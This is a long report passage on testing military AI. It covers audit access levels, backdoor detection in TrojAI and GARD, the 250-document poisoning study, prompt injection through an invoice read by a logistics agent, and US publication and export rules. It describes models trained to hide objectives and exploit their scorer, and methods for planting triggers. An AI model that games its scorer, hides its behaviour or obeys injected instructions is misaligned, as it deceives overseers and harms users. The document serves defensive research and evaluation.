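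In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then challenged four teams to discover what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. This supports the case for access, but the experiment can't show how much the weights contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data for clues.

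Internal tools did less well in a larger test, *AuditBench* (2026). Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it did not disclose when asked. They gave an AI investigator different sets of tools and counted how often it found the behaviour. It did best with tools that used other models to write varied questions for the suspect model. Internal tools sometimes helped, but several tools that produced good evidence in separate tests did not make the investigator more successful. DARPA's earlier programme had found much the same with people, who sometimes did no better at a task when given an explanation.

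Researchers probably still need to justify using internal methods on each task. A team that asks a company for its model's weights should first show what it can find from the model's answers alone, because that may be enough, and if it isn't, the company will want to know why.

### What each level of access allows

The table lists the main levels of access. The most important step is from reading a model's internal signals to changing them, because a team that can only read them can find correlations but can't run the causal experiment on the tyre tracks.

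| What the team gets | What it can find out | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Error rates, the effects of altered inputs, failures over long sessions | Which mechanism produced an answer |
| Answers with probabilities | How close a decision was, and small shifts that don't change the answer | The mechanism |
| Internal signals, read only | Whether the model represents a concept, and whether a signal gives warning of failure | Whether that signal causes the failure |
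| Internal signals, with permission to change them | Which signals cause a behaviour | Parts of the model that the owner doesn't expose |
| Full weights | All of the above, plus the effect of small changes anywhere and the behaviour of altered copies | Where the behaviour came from |
| Weights and training data | Which examples probably taught the behaviour | Anything missing from the training records |

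*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that outside auditors need more than a model's answers, and that companies could provide greater access without handing over a copy of the model. For instance, an auditor could work on a company's premises or send experiments to a server that returns only the results.

Most outsiders get much less access, usually only the model's answers. Some companies also return the probabilities of the most likely next words, or let customers train a private copy of a model further on their own examples while the company keeps the weights. Terms of service commonly forbid reverse engineering and using answers to develop a competing model. Some companies give researchers free credits, which reduce the price of access but don't change what researchers can see.

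Companies have understandable reasons to limit access to their models. The weights would be very valuable to a rival or a hostile government, and extensive access to a model's outputs alone can reveal part of the model. Carlini and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used ordinary customer access to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces afterwards. OpenAI has also hidden the full written reasoning of its reasoning models since September 2024, partly for competitive reasons.

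Other limits protect a company's reputation, and outsiders have less reason to accept them. A researcher looking for flaws may send thousands of requests that look like an attack, and the company can suspend the account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asked companies to promise not to ban or sue researchers who test their models in good faith. Without such a promise, researchers have a reason to avoid the questions most likely to embarrass their supplier.

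AI Forge has not said which of these levels it will provide. *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), a presentation by the programme's manager, lists "frontier model credits" and computing among the forum's resources. Such credits normally pay only for a model's answers. The first round is cloud-only, but GovSignals tells applicants to explain any need for a secure environment they would run themselves, so it has at least considered teams that handle sensitive material. A team that proposes a causal study of a frontier model should get the company's written agreement before Pitch Day.

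### Open models and shared machines

Research teams don't need a company's permission to study open-weight models. A team can read and change every signal in one, and publish instructions for others to repeat the work. A downloaded copy also stays the same for years, whereas a company can update or withdraw a model in the middle of a project. Most developers of open-weight models keep their training data private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, also publishes the data for its OLMo models.

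A large open model is still expensive to run. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Just holding the model in memory takes at least 11 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each, and few university laboratories have that many available.

The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University in Boston, lets researchers share a loaded copy of a large open model, so none of them has to pay for a full set of processors. NSF funded it with $9 million in 2024. A researcher writes a short program on an ordinary computer that specifies which of the model's signals to record or change. The service runs the program on the model and sends back the results. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman et al., 2025) describes the software.

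This arrangement wouldn't fully meet AI Forge's needs. It hosts open models, so researchers can't use it to find out how a company's unreleased model works, and a shared academic service is the wrong place for secret military photographs. Its design would suit a company well, though. The company could keep the weights on its own servers, run the researchers' experiments there, and limit how much internal data they could take away. The company would have to set that limit carefully, because enough of this data could help someone imitate the model.

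### The detector on an unreleased model

The level of access affects how much work it takes to run version two of the backdoor detector on a company's unreleased model. Suppose the patch the detector searches for is 10 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, so the team has 300 numbers to adjust. With the weights, the team can run each picture forwards and backwards through the model once to calculate how a small change to each number would affect the answer. With only answer probabilities, the simplest method is to change one number at a time and compare the result with that of the original patch, which takes 301 requests per picture.

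If the team uses 100 pictures, 20 possible labels and 50 rounds of adjustment, it needs 100,000 forward and backward runs with the model's weights, or about 30 million requests without them. At a tenth of a cent each, those requests would cost about $30,000, which a project with a $1.5 million budget could afford. Better sampling methods would reduce the number of requests. The bigger practical problem is that 30 million nearly identical requests look like an attack, so the company would have to exempt the team from its defences.

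If the detector raises an alarm, the team still has to find out whether the patch triggers a backdoor. The model may connect yellow squares with lorries for an innocent reason, such as yellow number plates in the training pictures. The team could look for an internal signal that responds to the square, then remove it to see what changes. If the signal carries a planted trigger, the model should label the disguised tank as a tank again and still recognise ordinary lorries. If it also stops recognising many ordinary lorries, it was probably using the square as a normal clue. That would still be a weakness, even if nobody planted it, because an enemy can paint a number plate on a tank.

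The team also has to measure how often the detector misses a backdoor in this model, which it could do without holding the weights. The company would make ten copies of the model and train five of them on poisoned examples chosen by an independent tester. The team would know that five copies have backdoors but not which ones. There are 252 ways to choose five copies out of ten, so a team that identifies all five has almost certainly done better than luck. If the team finds only three, an officer needs to know that before she relies on a clean result.

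A workable agreement would therefore give the team a hosted copy that stays unchanged until the project ends, permission to change internal signals, and a set of deliberately poisoned copies. The company would keep the weights. The agreement would also set out in advance what happens if the detector finds a real flaw. Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, which would be a reasonable starting point here. A company that wants an unlimited right to delay publication should pay for the work itself, because it is asking the university to act as a private consultant.

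## Robustness against deliberate attack

A classifier that mistakes a tank with a yellow square on it for a lorry will rarely do so by accident, because few tanks have yellow squares. Once an enemy learns of the mistake, every enemy tank can have one. Suppose a classifier misreads a tank under one in 10,000 of the patterns that mud, rust, shadow or paint could make on its hull. If chance picks the pattern, the error hardly matters. But an enemy with a copy of the classifier can try 30,000 patterns on a computer, and the chance that at least one of them works is

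1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If an enemy finds a pattern that hides a tank from a classifier and paints that pattern on the whole fleet, the classifier goes from missing one tank in 10,000 to missing nearly all of them.

Natural change and deliberate attack therefore need different remedies as well as different tests. Training on pictures of snow usually helps a model handle snow, because the weather doesn't adapt to the training, but training on pictures of tanks with yellow squares may only lead the enemy to try green triangles.

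Deliberate attacks are hardest to tell apart from natural changes in the data when a system keeps learning in service. A series of unusual images may mean that the unit has moved to a new region, or that an enemy is feeding the system images to corrupt it. If the system ignores them, it will fail in the new region, but if it learns from them, it may learn what the enemy wants. DARPA included methods for distinguishing these cases in its first list of AI Forge challenges.

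### Ways to attack a model

NIST (2025) publishes a taxonomy and standard terms for attacks on machine learning. For armed forces, the main threats are altered inputs, poisoned training data, backdoors and manipulated agents.

An attacker can alter a model's input without changing the model itself. In an example that DARPA used in 2019, changes to a stop sign made a classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit, though a human driver would still have recognised it. An attacker with a copy of the model can find such changes with the same calculation that the backdoor detector uses to search for patches. A physical sticker is harder to design because it has to work from many angles and distances. Matt Turek of DARPA, quoted in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), gave the example of a sticker that makes a model classify a tank as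 a school bus.

Poisoning changes what the model learns, either to make it perform worse or to plant a backdoor. The poisoned examples don't have to look wrong. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on software that recognises malicious PDF files. The attacker gives harmless files an unusual combination of features and correctly labels them harmless, so the model learns to treat the combination as a sign of safety. A malicious file with the same features may then get through.

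Clean training data does not rule out a backdoor, because an attacker who can reach the finished model can edit its weights directly. Reese and colleagues report that one method needed only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts to insert backdoors into language models with up to six billion weights. The backdoors often had success rates near 100%. A trigger can also be a situation rather than a visible mark. Evaluators in the same research programme trained a simulated wheeled robot to avoid obstacles on its way to a target, but to chase the obstacles if they flanked or followed it.

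AI agents give attackers another route because they read emails, web pages and files as part of their work. An attacker can hide an instruction in a supplier's invoice, and a logistics agent may follow it and send out a delivery schedule. The attacker needs no access to the model or its training data. An enemy who controls one agent in a group can also use it to feed false information to the others.

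### Why a fixed test flatters a defence

Suppose a team protects its classifier by blurring every picture slightly, since many patches that fool classifiers depend on fine detail. In a test on 1,000 pictures with patches designed against the unprotected model, blurring raises accuracy from 10% to 85%. That result holds for those patches, but an attacker who knows about the blur searches for a patch that fools the classifier after blurring. The new patch has coarser shapes, and accuracy falls to 15%.

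Let D be the defence and a(x) the version of picture x in the fixed test. In the notation used earlier, the test measures how often f(D(a(x))) = y, while robustness requires f(D(x′)) = y for every x′ in A(x), the set of versions that an attacker could produce. Since a(x) is one member of that set, the test score can't be lower than the robustness on the same pictures, and may be far higher.

An adaptive evaluation, in which the attackers know the defence and design their attacks around it, gives a more realistic score. That score is still only an upper bound on robustness, because better attackers might do more damage. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and three colleagues broke 13 published defences that their designers had tried to test adaptively. Designers are poorly suited to attacking their own work, partly because they stop when they run out of ideas.

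Testers can check whether an attack works properly by removing the limit on how much it may change the picture. An attack that can repaint the whole picture should be able to change the classifier's answer, for example by turning a tank into a lorry. If it can't, something is wrong with the attack.

A few defences come with a mathematical guarantee. In randomised smoothing, the system classifies many copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and takes a vote. If the vote is lopsided enough, a proof shows that no change below a certain size could have reversed it. That size is usually small, so a large painted patch can exceed it. Reese and colleagues still want more research on such guarantees, because attackers who adapt can easily break defences based on rules of thumb.

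### GARD: public tools for testing defences

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme started in 2019 and tried to improve both defences and the way they were tested. In *GARD*, DARPA complains that existing defences worked only against particular attacks and that researchers measured them in ways that might have nothing to do with security. The call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, allowed for contracts, grants, cooperative agreements and other transactions. Intel (2020) announced that it would be the prime contractor on a four-year project with Georgia Tech.

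In December 2021, DARPA (2021) released four resources that researchers from IBM, Google, MITRE, the University of Chicago and the software company Two Six Technologies had assembled:

- Armory is a test platform on which researchers can run a defence against known attacks, change the scenario and repeat the test.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a library of attacks and defences. It covers altered inputs and poisoning, as well as attempts to copy a model or extract information about its training data.
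- APRICOT is a collection of photographs for studying how well printed patches fool software that locates objects.
- Google's self-study collection contains "test dummies", which are defences that embody common ideas and that Google knows to be broken.

The dummies are the most original of the four. Students attack each one until they understand why it fails, and so learn the skill required for adaptive evaluation. Bruce Draper, who ran GARD, compared the approach to cryptography, where designers publish their methods so that others can try to break them. The comparison is fair for testing, but no defence for image classifiers has survived decades of public attack, as some cryptographic methods have.

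IBM's toolbox existed before GARD, and Draper said only that the programme "made it better", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*. The toolbox has the clearest record of later use. According to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, a conference presentation, IBM worked with a testing programme at the Pentagon's chief AI office to build a hardened version for military uses such as drones and surveillance.

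Armory's record is more modest. The original code now carries a notice restricting it to GARD's researchers. Ecosyste.ms, an index of scientific software, listed 66 copies made by other developers and no changes to the code for more than two years in its entry *ARMORY Adversarial Robustness Evaluation Test Bed*. The replacement for the original code, *Armory-library*, is for general users.

DOT&E's *GARD* (2022) shows that the Pentagon's operational test office was following GARD, and by March 2024 DARPA had given some of the project's tools to the Pentagon's chief AI office. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending. Turek called the resulting defences state of the art, and said that DARPA had developed some of the algorithms with Google researchers. DARPA doesn't appear to have published a final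 report with scores for each defence, so outsiders can't tell how much protection the defences provide.

The results also don't transfer easily to equipment in service. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), which announced the SABER programme of tests on real vehicles, acknowledged that most demonstrations of attacks had taken place in laboratories. Researchers there controlled the data and had access to the model's internals. An enemy without either advantage may find the attack much harder, so laboratory results may overstate the danger. They may understate it if the enemy can combine a painted patch with smoke, jamming and a stolen password, because few academic tests include such combinations.

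### TrojAI: judging a model without its training data

IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research agency, ran the Trojans in Artificial Intelligence programme (TrojAI) to find out whether software could detect a backdoor (the programme's "Trojan") in a finished model. IARPA had in mind an agency that buys a model from a supplier and never sees the training data. The programme began in 2020, and its final report, by Reese and colleagues, is dated January 2026.

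NIST and its partners built 19,264 models for the tests, about half of them with backdoors. In each round, they published some of the models so that research teams could develop detectors, and kept the rest secret. Each team submitted its detector as a sealed software package, which NIST ran on machines with no internet connection. The detector returned the probability that each model contained a backdoor. Because teams couldn't study the secret models or adjust their software while it ran, this was a much stronger test than asking researchers to report results on their own data.

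The teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights without running the model. It is quick and works best on small models when the team has similar models to compare, but the oddities are harder to detect in large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards to reconstruct the trigger, as in the earlier example, where the detector searches for a small patch that produces the label "lorry". Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the more successful, especially on larger models, though it needs far more computing.

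Many of NIST's backdoors worked on only one kind of object, and NIST trained the models to ignore the same patch anywhere else. A simple detector looking for a patch that turns almost any picture into a lorry would miss one that works only on tanks. To find it in a model with 20 labels, the detector would have to search 380 pairs of true and false labels instead of 20 single labels. Other triggers worked only in one position or one colour, and some were filters that tinted the whole picture, so there was no small patch to find.

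The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion in selected rounds. AUC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.50.

| Task of the tested models | Round | Secret test models | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Classifying images | February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 |
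| Judging the sentiment of a text | March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Answering questions about a text | September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 |
| Locating objects in images | August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Detecting malicious Android apps | November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 |
| Detecting hostile network traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Generating text (large language models) | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

These scores are good, but an officer also needs to know how many alarms would be false. If the ratings of clean and backdoored models form two bell curves of equal width, a detector that scores 0.92 and raises false alarms on 5% of clean models catches only about 63% of backdoored ones. When one model in 100 has a backdoor, about 11% of the detector's alarms are genuine. A clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor from one in 100 to roughly one in 260, compared with one in 940 for the imaginary detector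 described earlier.

### Where the TrojAI detectors failed

Small changes in the models could make a detector perform poorly. The evaluators took detectors from three consecutive rounds of image classification and ran each on the models from the other two rounds. A detector built by the chip designer Arm and the University of California, San Diego did well on models from December 2020 but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Detectors from a team that included Purdue University became more general over time, and some of its February 2021 versions also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones. Every team had to do a lot of new work to move to a different field, such as from images to text.

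A further analysis found that many detectors were robust to changes in model design or source data, but extremely sensitive to training settings, such as training length. They were also sensitive to the model's accuracy and the characteristics of the trigger. This is a problem for buyers, because a hostile supplier won't disclose the training settings or choose a trigger that the detector can easily find.

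The perfect score for large language models is the least reassuring in the table. NIST had only 12 secret test models in that round, and it made them by training existing models further, which leaves clearer traces than training from scratch. The triggers were also too easy to find. If the trigger phrase was "mercury laboratory thermometer", a backdoored model tended to complete the phrase when given only "mercury". After discovering this, NIST developed subtler backdoors.

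Evaluators then tried the four detectors that had scored 1.00 on 12 language models with weaker backdoors, which worked less than 95% of the time. The detectors' performance varied widely, and the worst did little better than guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, weaker backdoors had reduced the typical detector's score by less than 0.05. Twelve models are too few for a firm conclusion, but an attacker who can try a trigger many times may accept a backdoor that works one time in three.

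Detectors also flagged clean models, some of which had learned shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that resembled planted backdoors. Reese and colleagues call these "natural Trojans" and report that false alarms persisted throughout the programme. An enemy can exploit a shortcut that nobody planted, as with the yellow number plates, but an investigator deciding whether the supplier is a saboteur needs to know whether it was planted.

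Finding a trigger doesn't guarantee that a person will understand it. One TrojAI group entered a public contest to reconstruct triggers hidden in an image classifier. For each reconstruction, 100 people tried to identify the trigger from eight descriptions. With the group's reconstructions, 92% recognised a clownfish, but only 5% recognised the texture of elephant skin, which is worse than guessing. The group still came second in the contest.

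Removing a backdoor is harder still. TrojAI scored repairs by fidelity, the share of the attack's success that the repair removes multiplied by the share of ordinary accuracy that it keeps. A repair that cuts an attack's success rate from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 90% to 81% has a fidelity of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A method from SRI International, a research institute, corrected the model's internal signals as the model ran. It left the attack working on 7% of pictures containing the trigger and kept accuracy at 96% on ordinary ones. Deleting suspicious weights left the attack working on 24% and reduced the accuracy of models that had never contained a backdoor to 51%. Neither method can guarantee that a model is free of backdoors.

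NIST released the practice models and the code for packaging detectors, and let outside teams enter the public ranking. Reese and colleagues say the data sets became a standard in AI safety research, though they had hoped for more outside participation. Their account of the programme's impact mentions successor programmes at DARPA and IARPA but names no agency that screens its models with a TrojAI detector.

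The experiments resemble one real military task, checking a model before buying it. But the largest test models had nine billion weights, well below the size of frontier models. The organisers made later rounds harder, yet Reese and colleagues still list triggers that adapt to defences as a subject for future research. They also cite a 2022 theoretical result by Goldwasser and colleagues, that cryptography can in principle hide a backdoor so well that no efficient test will find it. I would use a detector with a good TrojAI score to reject some bad models early, but I wouldn't rely on it to clear a model for targeting.

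### Poisoning a language model with 250 documents

If detectors can't reliably find a backdoor, it matters how hard it is to plant one. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they learn from more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the study mentioned earlier. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) and two universities.

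The researchers trained language models with 600 million, two billion, seven billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight, a standard ratio, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, giving eight combinations of model size and data. They tried each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and ran each setup three times, for 72 models in total.

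Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens, to make the model write gibberish whenever its input contained the phrase. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard for a language model to predict. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack.

The attack needed more than 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. An earlier study assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

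In smaller experiments, the researchers resumed training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion weights, from its halfway point with poisoned text that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They also further trained an open-weight Llama model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo so that a trigger made them answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. For Llama, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the result. Llama behaved normally without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the backdoor.

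The study didn't show that anyone could poison a commercial chatbot this way. The largest model it tested was small by current standards; Meta trained its biggest Llama 3.1 model on nearly 60 times as much text. Producing gibberish is also a much simpler behaviour than, for example, leaking documents about a particular country. The researchers didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the Pythia experiments, continued training on clean text gradually weakened them.

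For the armed forces, the result is most relevant to language models that sift intelligence reports, because those models learn from the public web, where an enemy can publish 250 documents. It is weaker evidence about a drone's classifier, because an enemy would first have to get pictures into the army's own collection or poison a public model that a contractor uses as a starting point. A separate experiment would have to test whether the number of poisoned pictures needed also stays constant.

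The division of labour is a useful example for other partnerships because each party worked on what it was equipped to do. Javier Rando of Anthropic designed and ran the 72-model experiment with advice from two colleagues there. Alexandra Souly of the AI Security Institute ran most of the experiments on existing models. Earlier tests by Ed Chapman of the Turing Institute and Xander Davies of the AI Security Institute had suggested the main hypothesis. The Pythia experiments ran on a publicly funded supercomputer at the University of Birmingham. The partners jointly published a result unwelcome to every company that trains on web data, including Anthropic.

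The finding seems to have reached the Pentagon quickly. In its guide to AI Forge, DARPA warns about manipulated files and calls the number needed "constant", though it doesn't cite the study.

The researchers published their methods and results but withheld the code and data to avoid helping attackers. They argued that publishing favours defenders, because an attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first and a defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. This is persuasive for an attack that was already in the literature, but withholding the code makes the results harder to check. Another team could repeat the Pythia and Llama experiments on public models after rewriting the software. To check the main result, it would have to train dozens of models from scratch, which few universities can afford.

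## Fundamental research: what may be published and who may take part

The researchers who poisoned language models with 250 documents decided themselves to publish their findings and withhold their code. A university team working with American defence money may have to ask its sponsor before publishing. That depends mostly on whether its work counts as fundamental research. The classification also affects which foreign students and colleagues can take part.

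### A Cold War compromise

The term "fundamental research" comes from the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), better known as National Security Decision Directive 189. American officials worried that the Soviet bloc was collecting military technology, partly from university laboratories. The Pentagon and NSF had funded a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study of the problem, led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. It found that a lot of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific publication had contributed little to the loss.

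The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly. It excludes proprietary research and the industrial development, design, production and use of products, because companies and governments ordinarily restrict those results. Whether research qualifies therefore depends on how its results are treated, even when the subject is military. A study of backdoors in tank classifiers can be fundamental research, while a company's private study of photo-sorting software is not.

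The White House also said that an agency must classify such research if national security requires control, and should decide whether to do so before making the award. If the agency doesn't classify the work, "no restrictions may be placed upon the conduct or reporting" of it, except under a statute.

That exception is large, because export control laws are statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a commentary from the time, described the relief at universities but found a loophole in the directive and its accompanying memorandum. The directive is also only presidential policy, so a later president could withdraw it. In November 2001 Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed that it still applied, and the Department of War (2026) still uses the directive's definition of fundamental research.

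### Exports that never leave the laboratory

American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in the United States. Permanent residents don't count as foreign for this purpose. A university may therefore need a government licence before a doctoral student from China or Iran can work with controlled technology. The results of fundamental research are exempt from this requirement, but two government departments apply different tests for the exemption.

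The Commerce Department covers technology with both civilian and military uses. Its rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published* (2024) and the section that follows it. The results of fundamental research fall outside its control if the researchers intend to publish them, which means that they must be free to do so without restriction. A sponsor may still read a paper before publication for two purposes:

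- It may protect patent rights, as long as this delays the paper only temporarily.
- It may check that the paper doesn't accidentally reveal confidential information that the sponsor supplied.

If the researchers accept a broader restriction, the results lose the exemption, but they regain it when the restriction ends.

The State Department's rules cover weapons and the technical data behind them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.34 Public domain* (2022), only research at accredited American universities can qualify as fundamental, whereas a company laboratory's research can qualify under the Commerce rule. University research stops being fundamental if the university "or its researchers" accept restrictions on publication. A project may therefore lose its exemption if one professor promises a sponsor by email that it can approve her paper. The exemption also ends if the government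 funds the research and applies specific controls on who may see the results. The State Department's definition provides no way to regain the exemption afterwards.

Both exemptions cover the results of research. The Commerce rule expressly excludes controlled technology supplied for the research, which is important when a company lends a university its model.

### The disclosure clause

A project can pass both export tests and still need permission to publish. Under the standard clause for defence contracts, *252.204-7000 Disclosure of Information* (2016) in the Pentagon's supplement to the federal procurement rules (DFARS), a contractor may not give outsiders any unclassified information about the contract, or about a related programme, without written approval from the contracting officer. The rule covers slides and videos as well as papers. The contractor must ask at least 10 business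 days before release, but the officer has no deadline for replying. Subcontractors must send requests through the main contractor.

Information is exempt from the approval requirement if it is already public or if it comes from a fundamental research project that meets three conditions. The project must involve no covered defence information (roughly, unclassified information that the Pentagon requires contractors to protect). The agency, the contractor and the research team must have agreed on the project's scope. And the contracting officer must have determined in writing that the work is fundamental. Without that written determination, researchers need approval even for a conference poster, however sure they are that their work is fundamental.

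In the Department of Defense's *Fundamental Research* (2010), a memorandum that the clause cites, Ashton Carter, then the under secretary in charge of acquisition, gave contracting officers guidance on what counts as fundamental. Work paid for with basic research money (6.1) counts whether a university or a company does it. Applied research (6.2) counts if a university does it on campus. Carter allowed an exception for applied research if it is very likely to reveal how a military system performs, or a manufacturing technology unique and critical to defence, and the parties have recorded the restrictions in the agreement. The Department of Defense (2013) later revised the disclosure clause to carry out its guidance on fundamental research.

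Carter also told programme managers to identify fundamental work before they call for proposals and to say so in the call. Any restriction on publication must appear in the contract and match the call. If the nature of the research changes during the project, the managers should act on the change. A company with a restricted contract can pass part of the work to a university as fundamental research, and Carter ordered that the company's restrictions should not apply to that part.

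He also instructed agencies not to manage fundamental research in a way that limits the involvement of foreign researchers. He expected exceptions to be "extremely rare" and required senior management to approve each one.

### The detector under these tests

Version one of the backdoor detector easily qualifies as fundamental research because it uses only public models, nobody supplies confidential material, and nobody reviews the paper before the team publishes it. A Chinese doctoral student can work on the project without an export licence as long as the models themselves are uncontrolled. The disclosure clause normally doesn't apply if the Army pays through a grant. If the Army uses a contract instead, the team should ask for the written determination before it signs, while it can still refuse the terms.

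Version two tests a company's unreleased model, so the team has to treat the company's material separately from its own findings. The weights, training data and internal signals belong to the company and are not research results. Whether a foreign student needs a licence to see them depends on how the Commerce Department classifies them and on the student's nationality. The hosted copy described earlier reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the signals may be controlled.

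The findings can still be fundamental research if the company reads the draft only to remove confidential details that it supplied, such as the number of layers in the model. But if the agreement also lets the company remove the team's own discoveries as "confidential information", such as the discovery that a yellow square hijacks the model, the team isn't free to publish and the exemption no longer applies. The definition of confidential information is therefore probably the most important sentence in the agreement.

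The 90-day repair period suggested earlier may also cause a problem under the export rules. The Commerce rule permits review for patents and for the sponsor's secrets, but doesn't mention time to repair a product. If the team agrees in writing to wait, its findings may fall under the export rules until the 90 days end. Most work on backdoors in commercial models probably needs no licence anyway, but a team with members from several countries has to check. It would be safer to tell the company about the flaw on the day the team finds it, so that the company can repair it while the team writes and checks the paper, without giving the company any right to hold the paper back.

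If applied research money pays for version two, the university's work on campus falls under Carter's definition of fundamental research, but work by the company's engineers in their own offices does not. The parties can deal with this by asking for a written determination that describes each party's share of the work.

### Which partners the Pentagon will pay for

Since 2018 Congress has added limits that depend on a researcher's partners. Section 1286 of the 2019 defence act led to a list of foreign institutions that the Pentagon considers a threat to American research. *DoD Orders 30 Universities to Audit Foreign Research Collaborations* (Braverman, Schroeder and Tom, 2026), a law firm's guide for universities, reports that the list has about 130 entries, mostly in China, with others in Russia and Iran. Section 215 of the 2026 defence act bars the Pentagon from using that year's money to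 fund a university's fundamental research with a listed institution. An assistant secretary can waive the ban for an individual grant or contract in the interests of national security.

The department has gone further by policy. In January 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, issued a memorandum stopping research awards to companies on a separate list of Chinese military companies. He also ordered a shared database of risk reviews, more spot checks and, where feasible, automated monitoring of researchers' foreign ties. The department summarised the memorandum in *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*.

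Officials apply these rules using the decision matrix of March 2026. It bars collaboration with entities on any of 13 lists, including the Commerce Department's list of companies subject to special export restrictions. It also bars the use of their equipment in a funded project, so a funded team that photographed its test vehicles with a drone from a listed manufacturer would break the rule.

The ban on equipment might even affect version one of the detector. Some of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and the Commerce Department put Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, on its restricted list in January 2025. The matrix doesn't define "equipment", so a team can't tell whether a downloaded model counts. Counting one would be strange, because the armed forces have good reason to want Chinese models tested for backdoors, but the team should still get an answer in writing before it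 applies.

Short of an outright ban, officials look back over five years of a researcher's record. The rules apply to "covered individuals", meaning people essential to the project, such as its leaders. The matrix sorts their foreign ties into three groups:

| Tie | What officials do |
|---|---|
| Current membership of a "malign" foreign talent programme (one that pays researchers on abusive terms, such as hiding the arrangement, or that certain governments sponsor) | Refuse the award |
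| A planned collaboration on the project with a listed entity | Refuse the award |
| Past membership of such a programme, funding from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or certain patents filed abroad first | Require measures to reduce the risk |
| Past affiliation with a listed entity, or a co-author who works at one | Require measures to reduce the risk |
| Other international collaboration | Nothing |

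Suppose the detector team's leader wrote a paper in 2024 with a colleague at a Chinese university, and the Pentagon put that university on its list in 2026. Officials use the list in force when they review the proposal, so they should ask for some safeguard even though the collaboration broke no rule when it took place. But the Department of War tells them not to reject a proposal solely because of co-authorship. If the leader proposes to work with the same colleague on the new detector, the law forbids the award unless the assistant secretary waives the ban.

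Citizenship isn't a factor in the matrix, so a Chinese citizen with none of these ties needs no safeguards, but an American professor with an honorary post at a listed university needs them. Having studied at a listed university as an undergraduate or graduate student doesn't count as an affiliation.

The audits of August 2026 went beyond the projects the Pentagon pays for. On 17 August the department announced it had ordered 30 institutions to review all their academic, financial and research ties with entities on the Section 1286 list, and with organisations linked to renamed Confucius Institutes, the Chinese government's cultural centres. The institutions had to report by 31 August and end "problematic partnerships" to remain eligible for federal research money (Department of War, 2026).

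According to Physics World's *US orders universities to audit foreign research ties* (2026), Harvard, MIT, Cornell and Johns Hopkins were among the recipients. All four belong to the AI Forge forum. Physics World noted that losing money from DARPA and the Navy and Air Force research offices could close whole research groups. The department didn't explain why it chose these 30.

### What the limits protect, and what they cost

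The government argues that foreign rivals exploit American generosity. Michael said that the department had "zero tolerance" for partnerships that compromise national security, and Joseph Jewell, the assistant secretary for science and technology, presented the audits as a way to protect the department's investments in universities. Some evidence supports the audits. In September 2025 the House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported finding about 1,400 papers from the previous two years in which Pentagon-funded researchers had collaborated with Chinese partners. It linked more than half to China's defence research and industry.

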